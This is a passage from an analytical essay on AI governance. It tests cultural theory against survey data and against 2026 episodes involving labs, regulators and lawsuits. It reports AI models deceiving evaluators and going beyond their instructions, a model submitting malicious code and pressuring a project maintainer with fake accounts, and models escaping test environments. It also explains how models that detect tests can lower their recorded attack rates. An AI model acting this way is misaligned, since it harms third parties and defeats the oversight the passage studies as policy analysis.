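MIRI is harder to classify. Like the egalitarians in the climate debate, it expects one mistake to be irreparable. But egalitarians distrust central authority, while MIRI favors a hierarchist remedy: it wants governments to agree on a global "off switch" for developing superhuman AI. If people's beliefs about nature determine which remedies they favor, this combination should be rare. Yet Oldenburg and Papyshev chose MIRI because it is the largest and most established organization in its camp.

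These texts can't show how many framings exist, because Oldenburg and Papyshev picked the three groups in advance, and people who write manifestos have more consistent views than most. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues that even the division into an "Ethics" camp, concerned with present injustice, and an "Alignment" camp, concerned with losing control of future systems, is a stereotype. People in both camps support many of the same policies but disagree about much else, such as whether AI will soon be able to do most paid work and how far anyone can steer technology. Five independent yes-or-no questions would allow 32 combinations of answers. If there are only a few framings, most of those combinations must be rare, and a survey could check this by counting how many people give each one.

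### Tool or agent

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey sent to 1,090 AI experts, of whom 111 replied. About two thirds of the respondents were academics. They rated nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Respondents who thought future AIs would be tools without goals also tended to think that people could always turn them off and that the risk of catastrophe was overstated. Those who expected AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control were more likely to think technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

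Describing these as two worldviews goes somewhat beyond the data. The survey linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at 0.25 one answer explains only about 6% of the variance in the other. The experts also do not seem to be split between opposite extremes. When they were asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, the standard deviation of their answers was 1.19. It would have been 2 if half had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed, and 1.41 if equal numbers had chosen each of the five answers. There could still be two milder camps, but a single scale from unworried to worried would describe the answers about as well.

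The nine statements also did not cover fairness, markets or authority, so nobody can tell from them whether the experts who see AI as a tool are individualists, which is what a cultural theorist would most want to know.

### Degrees of worry

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* comes closest to the number of groups that cultural theory predicts. It sorts 5,255 American adults, whom the Pew Research Center surveyed in August 2024, into four classes. In three of them, the typical answers to questions about six AI risks, from biased decisions to lost jobs, were "somewhat concerned" (17.5% of adults), "very concerned" (42.8%) and "extremely concerned" (29.1%). The remaining 10.6% gave mixed answers and worried least. The classes therefore differ mainly in how much people worry about the same risks. Choosing four classes was also a judgment call, since the statistical fit kept improving up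 to seven, the most the researchers tried. They rejected five because one class would have contained only 1.5% of the sample.

People who were more alarmed about AI also generally considered speeding, drunk driving and phone use at the wheel worse problems in their communities, which the researchers see as further support for cultural theory. But the theory predicts selective fears, and these people may worry more about everything, as in Sjöberg's surveys.

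Outside activists' writing, present and future harms also look less like rival causes. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 120 AI researchers and 400 registered American voters how likely and how damaging 18 risks were. Both groups thought disasters such as the collapse of civilization were less likely than economic or ethical harms, but more damaging. Voters rated the risks higher overall and were keener to slow development. These averages could hide two opposing camps, but the researchers and voters at least did not take opposite sides.

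In the largest study, an experiment reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals aimed at safety roughly 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation roughly 44%, a difference of 12 percentage points. They also preferred government rules to company rules and international rules to national ones, but these preferences were only about a quarter as strong.

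Political ideology made no clear difference to these choices, which is a problem for cultural theory. Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with three questions on which egalitarians and individualists disagree: income equality, public or private ownership, and the government's responsibilities. If people's views of AI came from their ways of life, those who favor private ownership and accept inequality should have preferred rules written by companies. Contrary to Lundgren and Tallberg's own prediction, people on the left were no keener on government rules.

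People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety. This is almost obvious, since anyone who thinks something is dangerous will want to make it safer. Still, a regulator could predict a person's choice better by asking how risky they think AI is than by asking for their views on equality or markets.

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence on the other side in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*. They measured individualism and egalitarianism with questions like Kahan's in a 2021 survey of 3,524 American adults, and found that both strongly predicted attitudes to AI. But their main test compared a model that included four values with one that left out all four: individualism, egalitarianism, a general dislike of risk, and distrust of technology. The distrust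 scale included the statement "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable", which is nearly an opinion about AI already. They did not measure hierarchy or fatalism.

Political ideology may also affect support for AI regulation indirectly. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that ideology acts mostly through people's judgments of whether existing policy is adequate, and that it matters more among people who see AI mainly as a risk. Many respondents were both hopeful and fearful, so even dividing people into optimists and pessimists would misclassify them.

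### Looking for fatalists

A fatalist would regard AI as something other people will impose whatever anyone does. Many Americans are uneasy about the pace of AI. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published in October, 64% of American adults held that view. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 27% thought the pace about right and 8% too slow. But about eight in ten also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. People who had given up would have little reason to want the government to act.

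Respondents also showed signs of distrust. Few thought either party would handle AI better than the other, and 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of it. A person can want the government to act and still expect it to fail, so a poll about priorities can't rule out fatalism. Pollsters would also have to ask respondents how likely they think the government is to succeed, and whether people like them can influence it. Even then, polls would probably undercount fatalists, since people who see little point in acting are less likely to answer a survey.

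Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment offers a better clue. Fatalists see no point in trying to manage an unpredictable world, but the respondents who found AI's consequences unpredictable had a stronger preference for safety rules. However, they had to choose one of two proposals and could not answer that neither would make a difference.

Oldenburg and Papyshev call all three manifestos deterministic because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its author's remedy. They also think some critical scholars regard reform as futile. But people who warn that disaster is certain "unless" something happens are calling for action, so they have not resigned themselves to it.

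The table sets these findings against the four ways of life.

| Finding | Closest way of life | Where it does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen's manifesto | Individualism | Fits well |
| DAIR's research philosophy | Egalitarianism | Fits well, although many critical scholars also want state regulation |
| MIRI's call for a global off switch | Hierarchy | Egalitarian view of the danger |
| Experts who see AI as a controllable tool | Individualism, perhaps | No evidence about fairness, markets or authority |
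| Experts who see AI as an uncontrollable agent | Egalitarianism, perhaps | Same gap; MIRI holds this view and wants central control |
| Four classes of American adults | None | They differ mostly in how much they worry |
| Preference for safety and government rules | Hierarchy | Left-right ideology makes no clear difference |
| Demand for human control of AI | Hierarchy or egalitarianism | Most Democrats and Republicans share it |
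| Distrust of both parties on AI | Fatalism | People still want the government to act |

Many people would also appear in several rows. About half of the adults in the AP-NORC poll said promoting innovation was highly important. If eight in ten said the same about human control, at least three in ten must have said both (0.8 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.3).

### Do labs, regulators and civil society each have a worldview?

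Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a study of 302 responses to the European Union's draft AI Act, in which different kinds of organization framed their concerns in distinct ways. But people within each sector also disagree about the problem, so labelling labs individualist, regulators hierarchical and civil society egalitarian would be too simple.

Civil society fits worst because nonprofits such as MIRI, DAIR and AlgorithmWatch want different things. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, object to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. They argue that dialogue with its supporters is impossible while "one framework is designed to override the other". A government that invited only MIRI to speak for civil society would hear far more about extinction than about discrimination.

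Regulators fit a little better. The AI Act sorts systems into risk categories and attaches duties to each, which is very hierarchical. Yet Ericson, Carli and colleagues, in *AI Policy for Whom?*, consider it individualist because it mainly assesses harm to individual users and treats harm to groups as an exception. They want an explicitly anti-capitalist policy and would probably find market thinking in most laws, but their point about how the Act defines harm is fair. Governments also differ. China relies on central planning, while a 2025 American executive order presents regulation as a barrier to national leadership.

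Companies are not uniformly individualist either. Ortutay and Sanders note that leaders of some of the companies building the most powerful models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also surveyed 425 master's students who had just taken an AI course, most of whom worked in computing. The students were less individualist and more egalitarian than the general public, and supported government regulation about as much. Only about 12% worked directly on AI, so the survey is better evidence about programmers than about AI labs.

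The expert survey reports industry results separately, but they come from very few people. Industry respondents rejected the idea that safety work wastes time slightly more firmly than safety researchers did (average scores of 1.86 and 2.14). That difference is too small to be meaningful, since the safety researchers' group probably had only seven people: all nine of its averages match multiples of one-seventh, rounded to two decimals. The two groups differed much more on whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI (2.71 for industry and 1.29 for safety researchers).

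A cultural theorist who believes that people change their worldview with their setting could reply that these surveys measure employees, but that the lab's behavior is what matters. AI would be a good field for testing whether worldviews change this way, because researchers often move between labs, government institutes and nonprofits. If their public arguments changed in the predicted direction soon after each move, the link between sector and worldview would look much stronger. On current evidence, inviting one organization from each sector is a poor way to make sure that every framing is represented.

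### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

Bristow and colleagues trace much of the quarrel between the Ethics and Alignment camps to a factual disagreement about how likely people are to build AI they can't control. They also find a difference in values. Alignment researchers mostly want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while Ethics researchers give priority to those who are already worst off. The table separates questions of fact from differences in values in some common disputes.

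| Question | Kind of dispute | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Can people always turn off an AI that misbehaves? | Fact | Tests in which models have the chance to resist, repeated as they become more capable |
| Will advanced AIs try to preserve themselves? | Fact | Training experiments and studies of models' behavior |
| Can existing methods produce AI that does better research than the best scientists? | Fact | The results of building it |
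| Are AI companies too powerful? | Both | Evidence can show how much power they have, but not how much is too much |
| How much should future people count against people harmed today? | Value | No measurement |
| Who should decide how much risk everyone bears? | Value | No measurement |

Most of the statements that divided the experts are factual. When the survey came out in 2025, 42% agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about. AI has advanced so quickly since then that many of them would probably answer differently now, without having changed their values.

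Evidence on control may come too late to help, though. A test can show that people can turn off today's models, but not that they will be able to turn off a much more capable one. Until that evidence exists, people have to decide who bears the burden of proof, which is partly a question of values. Suppose one person would accept up to a 10% chance of catastrophe in return for the benefits of advanced AI, and another would accept only up to 1%. Both would go ahead if the estimated chance were below 1%, and both would stop if it were above 10%. Between those figures, they can agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do.

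Disputes that seem to be about values can also be about facts. Loi and colleagues complain that longtermists multiply a tiny probability of extinction by an enormous number of future people. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive, or about a million people if we also count, say, a trillion future people. Whether to count them is a question of values. But for someone who puts the chance at 10%, the expected loss is 800 million people already alive, which is enough to justify concern without counting future generations. Loi and colleagues disagree with that person mainly about the probability, which they regard as a guess presented as a measurement.

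People's wishes may also influence their beliefs. The statement that people can always turn AIs off received an average score of 3.4 from experts who wanted to build superhuman AI soon and 1.8 from those who never wanted to build it. Confidence that AIs can be turned off may make fast development attractive, or people who want fast development may persuade themselves that AIs can be turned off. Both sides could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on a test and on which result would change their minds.

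### A simpler classification

Two questions describe most of these findings better than the four ways of life do. The first is how likely a person thinks AI is to cause serious harm or escape control, and the second is whose interests and decisions they think should come first. Answers to the first account for most of the known differences among experts and the public. They don't distinguish Andreessen from DAIR, since neither expects AI to take over, but Andreessen and DAIR disagree completely about who should benefit from the technology and who should control it.

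Cultural theory is still useful for describing that disagreement. It provides a list of positions on authority, markets and equality, and two of the three manifestos match it well. More ambitiously, it predicts that these positions are linked to beliefs about danger, so a person's view of income equality should help predict their view of AI. That link appears in some activists' writing but is largely absent in the seven-country experiment.

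A direct comparison would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers could ask the same people about all four worldviews, how dangerous and controllable they expect AI to be, and which policies they prefer, and see which answers predict those preferences. The existing scales are unreliable, so researchers would need better ones to test the theory fairly. If the worldviews did not improve the predictions once researchers accounted for how dangerous people thought AI was, policymakers could drop the typology and ask people what they fear and whom they trust to deal with it.

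## Labs, regulators and civil society in 2025 and 2026

In 2026, labs, governments and campaign groups all made serious decisions about AI, based on quite different views of the problem. They mostly acted independently. When one of them changed course because of another, it was usually a lab responding to its own employees or to people who had tested its models. Groups outside the industry had much less effect.

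### Four episodes

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) says its main expected improvement was in handling tasks without human help. The ability that would have made the model valuable was therefore closely related to the behaviour that made it unsafe.

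OpenAI treated the danger as a model with bad tendencies and responded as a hierarchy would, by having specialists test the model against an internal standard. The results led OpenAI to distrust the model's behavior, so it changed its plans and withheld the model without a regulator's order. Earlier that month it had released GPT-6 Astra, even though it was the first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability under the company's rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that such a model, given the right tools, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rules required stronger safeguards for Astra but did not forbid its release, and OpenAI thought it could contain the danger.

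For the earlier release, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The later decision caused only a short delay, and OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The UK AI Security Institute is a government research body that tests models but has no power to ban them. In July 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Anthropic responded to the findings in October.

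This episode came closest of the four to a real exchange, because a lab and a government body examined the same failure and both published what they found. But they saw the problem in much the same way, as a question of what was wrong with the model. A campaigner with egalitarian views might have started with the maintainer, who had never agreed to take part, and asked why a government test could reach a stranger's project at all.

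The third episode began on 28 July, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* (the frontier is the most capable models at any given time). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Like the hierarchists in the climate debate, they wanted governments to arrange what no company would do alone.

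Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the direction. Amodei had already complained, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. The leaders seem to have been answering their employees, as the essay's title suggests, but in Amodei's case the letter may have hurried him without changing his mind.

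The government did not do what the employees had asked. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as running into "political intransigence" in Washington. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

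1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people.

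The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord does respond to recent disclosures by three of the signatories that their models had got out of test environments. But only companies and the president signed it, and none of its four layers gives the public a role.

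On 12 November, the American consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want to halt further development of the most advanced models, which is close to the pure egalitarian remedy.

The suit could interfere with other safety strategies because it cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. If a warning can become evidence against the company, its lawyers will advise everybody to stop giving warnings, and regulators and the public will know less. That had not happened by 30 November, 18 days after the suit, when Amodei called for binding rules and Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people.

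No company appears to have changed its plans because of the suit. Amodei still describes a halt as infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic did postpone training its next model from November to January, but he attributes this to work on security and alignment. Some lab employees agree with the plaintiffs more than their employers do. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones.

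### What the law already requires

Laws in the European Union and California impose duties on AI labs whether or not they sign voluntary commitments. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and under its timetable the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers in August 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026.

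| | EU AI Act | California's act |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the strictest duties | Presumed to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, mainly from developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce the gravest risks; protect it from theft | Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model; send the state summaries of the risks from internal use |
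| Incidents | Report serious ones without undue delay | Report critical ones within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
| Power over release | No approval needed beforehand, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | None |

A company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million for breaking the European rules, but only up to $1 million for one violation in California. California relies more on publicity and on protecting employees who report a catastrophic danger. Neither law requires the public's consent before a company releases a model.

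OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices match both laws. OpenAI states that it applies alongside the company's older Preparedness Framework, which can go further than the law and may define a catastrophe differently. California's definition starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework started at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The legal framework depends on how much computing power went into a model, but the company's own rules can cover a dangerous model below the legal threshold. Each set of rules can therefore cover cases that the other misses, and the company can follow both without deciding which definition is better.

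### Three elegant rules for releasing a model

Deciding whether to release a frontier model is a good test of what clumsiness would mean in practice, because each way of life suggests a fairly definite rule. Suppose a lab has trained a model that finds security flaws much better than earlier models did. Software companies want to use it to repair their products, and criminals want to use it to break into them.

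Under a purely hierarchical rule, an expert agency would test each model against fixed thresholds, and no lab could release a model without the agency's licence. Every lab would face the same standard, which matters when a single careless lab can cause a disaster. But the agency would find only the dangers it had thought to test for. Its officials would also have reasons to be too strict, because people would blame them for an accident but rarely notice a useful product that never appeared.

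An individualist rule would leave the decision to the lab and make it pay for any harm. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, has argued for roughly this. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks wants product liability to discipline the companies instead of an approval regime. Europe will soon have some of both liability and approval, because its strict liability rules start on 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless.

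Liability works well for harms that a company can afford to pay for. Suppose a new model would earn a lab $2 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so releasing the model would do more harm than good. But if the lab is worth $50 billion, it can't pay more than that, so its expected liability is only $0.5 billion and it gains $1.5 billion on average by releasing the model. Liability also doesn't help people who die before the case reaches court.

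The egalitarian rule would keep the model off the market until the lab had shown that it was harmless and the people who bear the risk had agreed to its release. A randomly chosen panel of citizens might hold a veto. The rule would protect people whom companies and officials tend to overlook, and would at least address who may impose a risk on whom, which the other rules leave out. But nobody can prove that a model this capable is harmless, so the rule would amount to a ban. Hospitals that need their software repaired could not use the model, while attackers might obtain a similar one elsewhere.

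A portfolio would run all three rules separately. The agency would issue licences, courts would award damages, and the panel would publish its verdicts. In some respects this would protect better than any one rule, since a harm the agency overlooked might still lead to a lawsuit. But the panel might worry about hospitals while the agency tested for attacks on banks, because neither would have to read the other's work. The lab's lawyers, expecting lawsuits, would tell staff to put as little as possible in writing, leaving the agency less to inspect.

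### A clumsy rule

In a clumsy rule, each part would also have to address an objection from people who prefer another part. The table gives one version, reconstructed from the theory, but other bargains are possible.

| Part of the rule | Objection | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| An agency tests the model and can block it | Individualists: small firms can't afford this, and officials may take years | Only models above a set level of ability need the full tests, and the agency must decide within 60 days and publish its reasons |
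| The developer pays for harm | Hierarchists: a bankrupt company pays nothing | The developer must buy insurance, or pay into a public fund, before release |
| A citizens' panel chooses which harms the agency must test for, and how much risk is acceptable | Hierarchists: lay people can't judge technical tests. Individualists: the panel could stall forever | Experts run the tests, and the panel must state in advance what result would satisfy it |
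| The developer reports incidents to the agency in confidence | Egalitarians: secrecy protects the company | The agency publishes each report after 90 days, without details that would help an attacker |

For the model that finds security flaws, the panel might decide that attacks on hospitals matter most. The agency would then test for those as well as for attacks on banks. If the model could break into common hospital software, the agency might let the lab release it to the software's makers first and to everyone else 60 days later, once the makers had repaired the flaws. The lab could still sell the model, and an insurer would charge it less for waiting. Nobody would have to agree on whether the underlying problem was weak oversight, poor incentives or a company taking risks with other people's lives.

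The deadline is the hardest part. If the agency has not decided after 60 days, an individualist will want the release to go ahead and an egalitarian will want it to wait. For most models the parties could compromise, perhaps by allowing a small release. They can't do that with a model that might cause irreparable harm, because even a small release could be enough to cause it. The rule would have to make such a model wait, which is the egalitarian position.

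The rule also starts too late. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to outside systems during internal testing. OpenAI responded in August by tightening its controls and pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behavior. Mascellino mentions four cases in which Claude models did something similar from test environments. A licence for public release would not have prevented any of these incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* accordingly sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release, and a clumsy rule would need to do the same.

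### Amodei's proposals

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible law for frontier labs with five elements. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

- Risk assessments: a company assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
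- Testing: government agencies, or organizations that they license, test every frontier model, and the government can block its release, its internal use or further training.
- Embedded evaluators: outsiders work inside each lab with roughly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit: a company may not use a much more capable new model to improve its successors until a waiting period has passed.
- Pacing: the law moderates how fast AI advances across the industry.

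Most of this is hierarchical, but some details answer objections from other perspectives. An individualist would want safeguards against officials acting arbitrarily or in secret, and the proposals would make officials follow a defined procedure to block a model. The proposals also avoid the release rule's main gap by covering training and internal use.

Amodei's account of how labs improve one another is surprisingly individualist. He says recruits often join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become interested in the practice. He compares this "Race to the Top" to Adam Smith's invisible hand. It could plausibly spread practices that attract staff, but it is much less likely to spread expensive ones that few recruits care about. Amodei himself writes that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone, because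 one company's defection is enough to put the public at risk.

The waiting period is easy to mistake for a pause. VandeHei and Allen give its proposed length as 60 to 90 days, and the lab could continue its research in that time with older models. The delay therefore depends on how much faster research goes with the new model. If the new model multiplies the speed by *s*, a wait of *W* days postpones the next model by

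delay = *W* × (1 − 1/*s*)

because the lab does the work of those *W* days anyway, only more slowly. With a model that speeds up research by 10%, a 90-day wait costs about 8 days. With one that doubles the speed it costs 45 days, and with one that makes research ten times as fast, 81 days. The rule would hardly affect a lab whose models contribute little, and would take effect just when AI began to improve itself quickly. Anthropic has already adopted a voluntary wait of 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period that Amodei wants the law to require.

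The five elements leave out the clumsy rule's citizens' panel and insurance. Evaluators and officials would learn a great deal about the risks, but the people who bear those risks would have no formal say in how much is acceptable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had made a related complaint about the September essay. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the danger worse, but asks why the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The November essay partly meets this objection by calling for a law as well as voluntary steps, but it still gives the power to experts.

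### The charge of regulatory capture

On the day the November essay appeared, Sacks accused Amodei of regulatory capture. The term usually means that an industry has gained control of the agency that regulates it, but Sacks used it slightly differently, to mean rules that large companies can afford and startups can't. He wrote that risk assessments and audits "are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He thinks they would not work at all for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use.

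The arithmetic supports his argument if the rules apply to everyone. A $20 million audit would take 0.2% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year, but twice the revenue of a startup that earns $10 million. A large company might welcome such a rule because it would remove many competitors at little cost to the company.

Amodei can reply that his proposals concern only frontier models, which startups rarely train, and that a law can exempt small companies explicitly. California's law exempts companies below $500 million in revenue from most of its duties. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long warned about small models, especially those that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Exempting these models would leave a real danger unregulated, while including them would impose the burden Sacks describes. A cheap screening test for every model,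 with the full audit only for those that show dangerous abilities, would reduce the problem but not remove it, because somebody can make a harmless model dangerous after it has passed.

The charge has more force against pacing the whole industry. If every lab has to slow down by the same amount, the leader stays in front, and in late 2026 Anthropic was one of the leaders. Sacks and Karpf agree on this point, though Sacks wants less regulation and Karpf wants regulation that the companies do not write. The speed limit partly answers the charge, because it most restricts a lab whose new model is very good at research. Even if Amodei is sincere, that doesn't settle the matter, because the rule he proposes could still happen to protect his company.

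CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes Sacks as saying that the fears are "becoming a panic". If he is right that serious harm is unlikely, and that any harm will be small enough for companies to pay for, his own remedy, liability, may be sufficient. The example of the $50 billion lab shows why it is not sufficient otherwise.

The embedded evaluators are at risk of capture in the ordinary sense. They will work among the lab's staff, depend on the lab's cooperation and may hope to be hired by it later. The outside auditors in the White House accord face the same risk if companies choose and pay them. A public agency could assign the evaluators, pay them from a levy on the labs and move them every year or so. If the levy were based on revenue, small companies would pay little, which would also answer part of Sacks's objection.

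### Clumsy, a portfolio or a stalemate?

In the United States, the dispute over a binding federal law was at a stalemate in early December 2026. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. The stalemate was unusual because several of the companies that would be regulated were asking for regulation. OpenAI has said that it will work with other labs on voluntary standards "with or without government support". Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for the November proposals outside Anthropic.

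The stalemate may end after Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, as they have said that AI will be a priority. Stanton quotes two public policy professors who disagree about what will follow. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the president to veto any regulation, and Congress would need two thirds of each house to override him. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks that some Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing and may cooperate.

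The arrangements in Europe, Britain, California and the labs form a portfolio of tests, published frameworks, fines, voluntary delays and lawsuits, most of which operate largely independently of the others. Exchanges, such as those over Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, are mainly between labs and technical evaluators, who disagree about particular models but largely share a definition of the problem.

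A cultural theorist could object that this demands too much harmony, since in the individualist route to clumsiness, rivals criticize and constrain each other without ever agreeing. There was plenty of that in 2026, but too little of the criticism changed anyone's policy to make the objection convincing. The clearest changes of course, OpenAI's pause in August and its cancellation in September, followed failures that the company had found itself. Critics and employees may have contributed to Amodei's turn towards binding law. The people who wanted a halt have so far received only a refusal.

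### Evidence that the arrangements reduce risk

The strongest evidence is about individual decisions. OpenAI's tests kept a deceptive model away from the public, and the test of Claude Mythos 5 exposed a serious failure. It is much harder to tell whether the overall risk has fallen, because a shelved model can still do harm inside the company that built it, and a lab that slows down may only let a less careful lab overtake it.

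A newer model may attack less often in tests only because it more often suspects that it is being tested, so a lower attack rate does not establish that it is safer. Suppose a model attacks in 20% of the cases it believes are real and in 2% of those it suspects are tests. If it suspects 10% of the tests, evaluators will record attacks in 18.2% of them. If a later version suspects 60%, they will record attacks in 9.2%, even though its behavior in real cases is the same.

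Incident counts have a similar weakness now that companies and laws have made reporting more common. If companies report 20 of 100 incidents one year and 36 of 60 the next, reports rise by 80% while incidents fall by 40%. To interpret the totals, regulators would need a fixed definition of an incident, a measure of how much companies used their models, and some independent check on how many incidents went unreported.

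The embedded evaluators make a better test possible. An agency could secretly plant a known flaw in some of a lab's test models, such as a tendency to lie about one subject, and record whether the lab's own staff, the evaluators and an outside auditor each find it. Repeating this with different flaws would show how reliable each group is and how often all three miss the same flaw, which counting the layers in an accord cannot reveal.

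## Do lessons from climate and water carry over to AI?

The climate and water cases are a reasonable guide to AI failures that people can notice and correct, such as unfair hiring software, but a poor guide to failures that nobody could undo. How well the comparison holds therefore depends on how quickly AI develops and whether its worst failures would leave anyone able to learn from them.

| | The Rhine | Climate | Nepal's dams | The most capable AI |
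|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Decades | Decades, though each year's emissions add to the warming | Years, before construction starts | Disputed, perhaps only a few years |
| Reversibility | Mostly reversible, apart from polluted sediment | Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries | A cancelled dam can return, but a flooded valley is hard to restore | A company can withdraw a model but can't recall downloaded copies; a loss of control might be permanent |
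| Learning from failures | Good, with constant measurement | Slow, because effects take decades to appear | Possible from one dam to the next | Good for common faults, poor for a first catastrophe |
| Decisive actors | A few governments and large companies | Most governments and billions of consumers | Nepal's government, its lenders and later India | A few labs and governments for new models, millions of people for their use |
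| Can rival remedies coexist? | Yes | Mostly | Not with the first Arun-3, whose loan terms blocked other dams | Mostly, but not halting and racing |

### The time available

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their progress by their time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The testers pay professionals to attempt over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and average the times of those who succeed. They then run a model six times on each task and fit a curve to its results:

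chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of succeeding on a two-hour task and an 80% chance on a half-hour task. The horizon does not measure how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish several times faster than people.

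*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026 it was doubling faster, at an estimated rate of about once every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best public models had reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks, up from about one hour in March 2025. At the newer rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with about threefold at the older rate.

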